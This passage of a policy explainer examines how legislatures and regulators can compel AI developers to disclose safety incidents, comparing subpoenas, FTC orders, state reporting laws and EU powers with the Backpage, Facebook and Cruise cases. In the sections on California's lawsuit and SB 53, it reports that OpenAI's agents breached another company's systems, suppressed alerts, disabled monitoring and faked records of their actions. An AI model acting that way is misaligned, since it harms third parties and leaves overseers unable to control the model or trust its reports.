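| Oversight letter | Nobody | Nothing | Bad publicity; possible prosecution for lying to a committee | Anyone the lawmaker or company chooses |
| Congressional subpoena | The person or company named | Documents or testimony | Contempt, or a court order to comply | The committee, which may publish it |
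| California investigative subpoena | The person or company named | Documents, answers or testimony | A court order to comply | State investigators; the public if the evidence reaches court |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) special order | The companies named | Written answers to set questions | About $700 a day; prosecution for a willful lie | FTC staff; the public if the FTC publishes a report |
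| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Notice of a critical safety incident within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation for the largest developers | A state emergency office; the public gets a yearly summary |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Notice of a critical safety incident within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | A new state office |
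| EU information request | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU | The documents and information requested | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission's AI Office |

A subpoena for documents can obtain only what someone has already written down. OpenAI and Anthropic did not tell Greg Casar how often their models had exceeded their authority in the past year. If neither company has counted, a subpoena for documents would not produce the number. An FTC order could make the companies count, because it requires answers as well as records.

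### How the Senate got Backpage's files

In April 2015 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations asked Backpage how it screened advertisements for signs of child trafficking. Backpage sent its general counsel for an interview and then ignored the follow-up questions. The subcommittee issued a subpoena in July, and Backpage replied that the subpoena violated its First Amendment right to free speech. The appeals court opinion in *Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations v. Carl Ferrer* (Tatel, 2017) describes the long fight that followed.

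In October the subcommittee withdrew its subpoena and sent a new one to Backpage's chief executive, Carl Ferrer. The statute that lets the Senate sue to enforce a subpoena covers "any natural person" but does not mention private companies, which probably explains the change. Ferrer produced a few documents and refused to search for more. The Senate voted unanimously to take him to court, and on 5 August 2016 a judge ordered him to comply within ten days. Ferrer asked three courts in turn to suspend the order. On 13 September, the day the Supreme Court refused, he handed over about 110,000 pages.

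According to the subcommittee's final report, these files showed that Backpage's screening software deleted words such as "lolita" and "teenage" from advertisements for sex and then published the edited ads. The report also revealed that Backpage had deliberately underreported suspected child trafficking to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), as NCMEC's *Backpage Update* notes. A company would be very unlikely to admit to either practice in response to a voluntary request.

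Backpage changed its conduct quickly, at least on the surface. It closed its adult section on the eve of the subcommittee's hearing in January 2017, according to Reuters' *Backpage.com Shuts Down its Adult Section After Government Pressure* (2017). The closure came only hours after the subcommittee's report became public, according to *They did not turn away ads selling children*, from Senator Claire McCaskill's office. At the hearing, Ferrer and other executives refused to answer questions, citing their right not to incriminate themselves. California had also brought criminal charges against the site's founders, but the timing makes the Senate investigation the most likely cause of the closure.

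Many advertisers moved to another part of the site. In Fox News' *Prostitution still thrives on Backpage despite site shutdown of adult section*, a police officer said they were now using the dating section, and the Miami Herald's *Despite closing of adult section Miami Backpage girls thriving online* found dozens of them there.

Congress then passed FOSTA, a law that made it easier to prosecute and sue websites that knowingly assist sex trafficking. Senators who had led the investigation were among its main supporters. But federal authorities didn't need the law to shut down Backpage, which they seized on 6 April 2018, five days before the president signed FOSTA.

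The inquiry therefore contributed to all three outcomes, but the main batch of documents arrived 17 months after the first question. At that speed, Senator Josh Hawley's investigation of OpenAI, which began in September 2026, would get the company's files in February 2028.

Backpage may have resisted unusually hard because its business depended on what it was hiding. Inside Political Law's *The Senate's District Court Win in the Backpage Subpoena Fight* (2016) observed that most private companies cannot withstand the bad publicity of contempt proceedings. A frontier developer that sells to banks and governments would probably comply sooner than Backpage did.

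### What the Backpage case left unsettled

The subcommittee never received the documents that Ferrer withheld as confidential communications with lawyers. After the subcommittee closed its investigation, the appeals court dismissed the case as moot and cancelled the lower court's rulings. Inside Political Law's *D.C. Circuit Dismisses Major Case Concerning Attorney-Client Privilege* (2017) notes that this ended a case that might have settled whether Congress can demand such documents. An AI company that runs its incident investigations through its lawyers could still try the same defence.

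The appeals court also held that judges cannot order a congressional committee to return, destroy or refrain from publishing documents it obtained for a legitimate inquiry. Courts can order federal agencies to return documents, so an AI company has a legitimate reason to resist a subpoena for its model designs more strongly when it comes from Congress, since a leak or a decision to publish could not be undone.

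The same rule can help a committee that receives documents from a whistleblower. Tatel cites an earlier case in which a paralegal stole a tobacco company's papers and had them delivered to a House subcommittee. The rule prevented the company's lawyers from forcing members of Congress to return the papers, but it did not protect the paralegal, whom the law firm sued.

### Why Parliament could not reach Mark Zuckerberg

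In 2018 a House of Commons committee investigating disinformation repeatedly invited Mark Zuckerberg to testify. Zuckerberg appeared before American and European lawmakers but declined the committee's invitations and sent Facebook's chief technology officer instead, Silicon UK reports. In November the committee and legislators from other countries questioned another Facebook executive, who sat beside an empty chair meant for Zuckerberg, according to Business Insider.

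The DCMS Committee's final report, *Disinformation and 'fake news'*, published in February 2019, complained that Zuckerberg had "shown contempt" towards the committee (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2019). The finding carried no penalty. The House of Commons last fined anyone in 1666, and it cannot compel someone in California to travel to London.

The committee had much more success with the head of Six4Three, an American software company, who was in London on business in November 2018. Six4Three was suing Facebook and had obtained internal Facebook documents through the lawsuit. The Commons' serjeant-at-arms, the official who enforces its orders, reportedly went to his hotel and gave him two hours to hand them over. He eventually did, and the committee published about 250 pages. They showed that Facebook had let selected companies keep access to data about users' friends after it cut off other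 developers. Facebook objected that Six4Three had chosen the documents to support its lawsuit.

British lawmakers could use this power on at least one frontier developer. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a Commons committee could summon its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, far more effectively than OpenAI's Sam Altman. The British lawmakers who accused DeepMind of breaking a promise in 2025 were not acting through a committee.

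### California's subpoena and lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. He served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), published the next day. The subpoena demanded more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

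None of the documents appear to be public. California law generally bars investigators from revealing information obtained through such a subpoena, except in legal proceedings. The subpoena came too late to have caused OpenAI to warn other organisations about its agents, though the investigation may have encouraged those warnings.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, 47 days after serving the subpoena. He claims that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

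The evidence Boone describes came from OpenAI's own publications. In early October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta also alleged that the extent of OpenAI's violations was unknown because of its "lack of transparency". This suggests the subpoena had not yet answered his main questions, although he may have chosen not to reveal some of what he had.

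OpenAI replied that its response to the attack had been "extensive and transparent", that every major AI lab faces the same problem, and that it would keep sharing information with Bonta's office. If the lawsuit proceeds, Bonta can demand more documents and question witnesses under oath, and some of that evidence could become public at trial.

In 2025, senators asked Meta for its records on chatbots and minors, and considered what they received incomplete. In January 2026, court filings in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta made public internal messages in which child-safety staff had objected to romantic chatbots two years earlier. Meta accused the state of picking documents selectively.

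### The orders to chatbot companies

On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their chatbots affect children. It asked how the companies tested for harm before and after release, enforced age limits and made money from users' attention. The FTC can issue such orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act without suspecting a violation. The companies had 45 days to respond.

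Almost 15 months later, the FTC does not appear to have published any findings from the answers. That does not mean the companies refused to answer, because earlier FTC studies also took a long time. A study of partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers took about a year, from orders in January 2024 to a staff report in January 2025 (FTC, 2025), and one of social media and video companies took almost four years. Such reports often combine the companies' answers, which makes it harder to tell what any one company did.

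The penalty for ignoring an FTC order is about $700 a day, or roughly $255,000 a year. A large company could easily afford that, so the real pressure to comply comes from the chance that the FTC will ask a court to enforce the order.

A separate FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies became public on 30 September 2026. Telecompaper's *FTC confirms investigation into AI companies over safety concerns* reports that a spokesperson confirmed it but declined to say more. The FTC may therefore hold two sets of answers about the same industry, neither of which the public has seen.

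### Reports that developers owe without being asked

Letters and subpoenas depend on somebody knowing enough to ask, and a standing duty to report helps with this problem. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

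The law's definition of an incident is narrow. It covers:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face attack does not clearly fit any of these categories. Nobody is known to have been hurt. Some of OpenAI's agents faked records of their actions, so the last category might apply, but a lawyer could argue that the deception did not show a greater risk of catastrophe. An AI model can therefore break into another company's systems without clearly triggering a duty to report.

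SB 53 may do more to reveal what happens with unreleased models. The largest developers must regularly send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally to the state. But these summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the emergency office must publish a yearly summary that does not identify companies. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how many incident reports it has received. No fine under SB 53 appears to be public either.

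The European AI Office has stronger powers. It can demand documents, ask follow-up questions and test a model itself. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine companies for incomplete or misleading answers. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, developers should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. That category fits the Hugging Face attack much better than California's definition does.

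The size of the fines matters too. Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue has a 10% chance of being caught if it hides an incident. California's maximum fine for one violation would cost it $100,000 on average, and the EU's maximum would cost it $60 million. If hiding the incident saves the company $5 million, only the EU's fine would make disclosure cheaper. But no fine under these powers appears to be public, and four months is too short to judge the powers.

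### What happened when Cruise left out a fact

Driverless cars offer better evidence, because American regulators have required their operators to report crashes since 2021. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration did not mention the dragging.

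California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned what Cruise had left out from another agency, and suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine, and admitted that it had filed a false report. The legal duty to report did not make Cruise candid, and officials discovered the omission because the car had recorded a video and more than one agency was asking questions. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines. California has no comparable permit that it could withdraw from a frontier AI developer.

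### Can audits do better?

An auditor can look for incidents that a company has missed or hidden. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028, under a law that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026. No other American state requires this, and nobody knows yet how thorough the audits will be.

The accuracy of audits will depend largely on who chooses and pays the auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally hired their own auditors, who often falsely reported that pollution was just below the legal limit. For one group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met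 the limit, and the factories also reduced their pollution. AI safety is harder to measure than pollution, so the independence of auditors may matter even more.

In late September 2026, OpenAI and other developers promised the White House more internal oversight and independent auditing under a nonbinding agreement. Duball reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane acknowledged the companies would have to make these commitments "more specific". Two weeks earlier, 20 organisations had told Senate leaders that voluntary audits would reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked for mandatory independent audits and government-set safety standards.

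### Objections to compulsion

Companies can give evasive or misleading answers to legal demands too. In 2014 Facebook told the European Commission, which was reviewing its purchase of WhatsApp, that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. Two years later Facebook announced that it would link the accounts. The Commission found that Facebook staff had known in 2014 that automatic matching was possible, and fined the company €110 million but let the merger stand.

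A company can also overwhelm a committee with documents. At two minutes a page, one person would need about two working years to read the 110,000 pages that Ferrer handed over in September 2016. The subcommittee published its report four months later, so reading every page by then would have taken about six people working full time, and AI logs would take far longer to read.

Legal demands may also discourage employees from writing things down. Judges in two antitrust cases criticised Google for letting employees' internal chats auto-delete when it should have preserved them. At an AI company, missing records could make models less safe as well as harder to investigate, because engineers learn from frank accounts of what went wrong. A rule specifying which tests and incidents developers must record, and how long they must keep the records, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

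Powers to compel disclosure can be abused for partisan ends. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked an FTC demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. Congress has used its powers in a similar way. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor AI. He had already subpoenaed several large technology companies over alleged censorship of social media.

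Standing duties are less open to this abuse, because a legislature writes the questions in advance and every large developer has to answer them. Subpoenas are more flexible and better suited to unexpected events, so lawmakers probably need both.

### Who could demand answers in 2027

In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary ask AI developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Currently, a company that has never measured a risk can stay silent and look no worse than one hiding a bad result. If it had to prove that it was taking reasonable steps, the missing measurement would count against it.

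The proposal's value would depend on details that the senators had not settled in public. A secretary who could ask for proof might choose not to, or might keep the answers secret, as the Commerce Department did with its reasons for restricting Anthropic's models. Congress could address both problems by requiring regular reviews and having the department send the results to congressional committees. The talks had not produced a law by early December.

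Once Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, Casar will need to persuade only one House committee chair to demand the information that OpenAI and Anthropic did not give him. In the Senate, Hawley will lose his chairmanship. Richard Blumenthal, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that investigated Backpage, may become its chair and could then issue subpoenas without Republican agreement.

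Enforcing a subpoena will be harder. President Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute anyone for contempt. The Senate could sue, as it did in the Backpage case, but that vote was unanimous, and a determined minority could block another. The House could also sue, though its subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends. Ferrer held out for 14 months after the first subpoena to Backpage, which is more than half of the new Congress's 24-month term.
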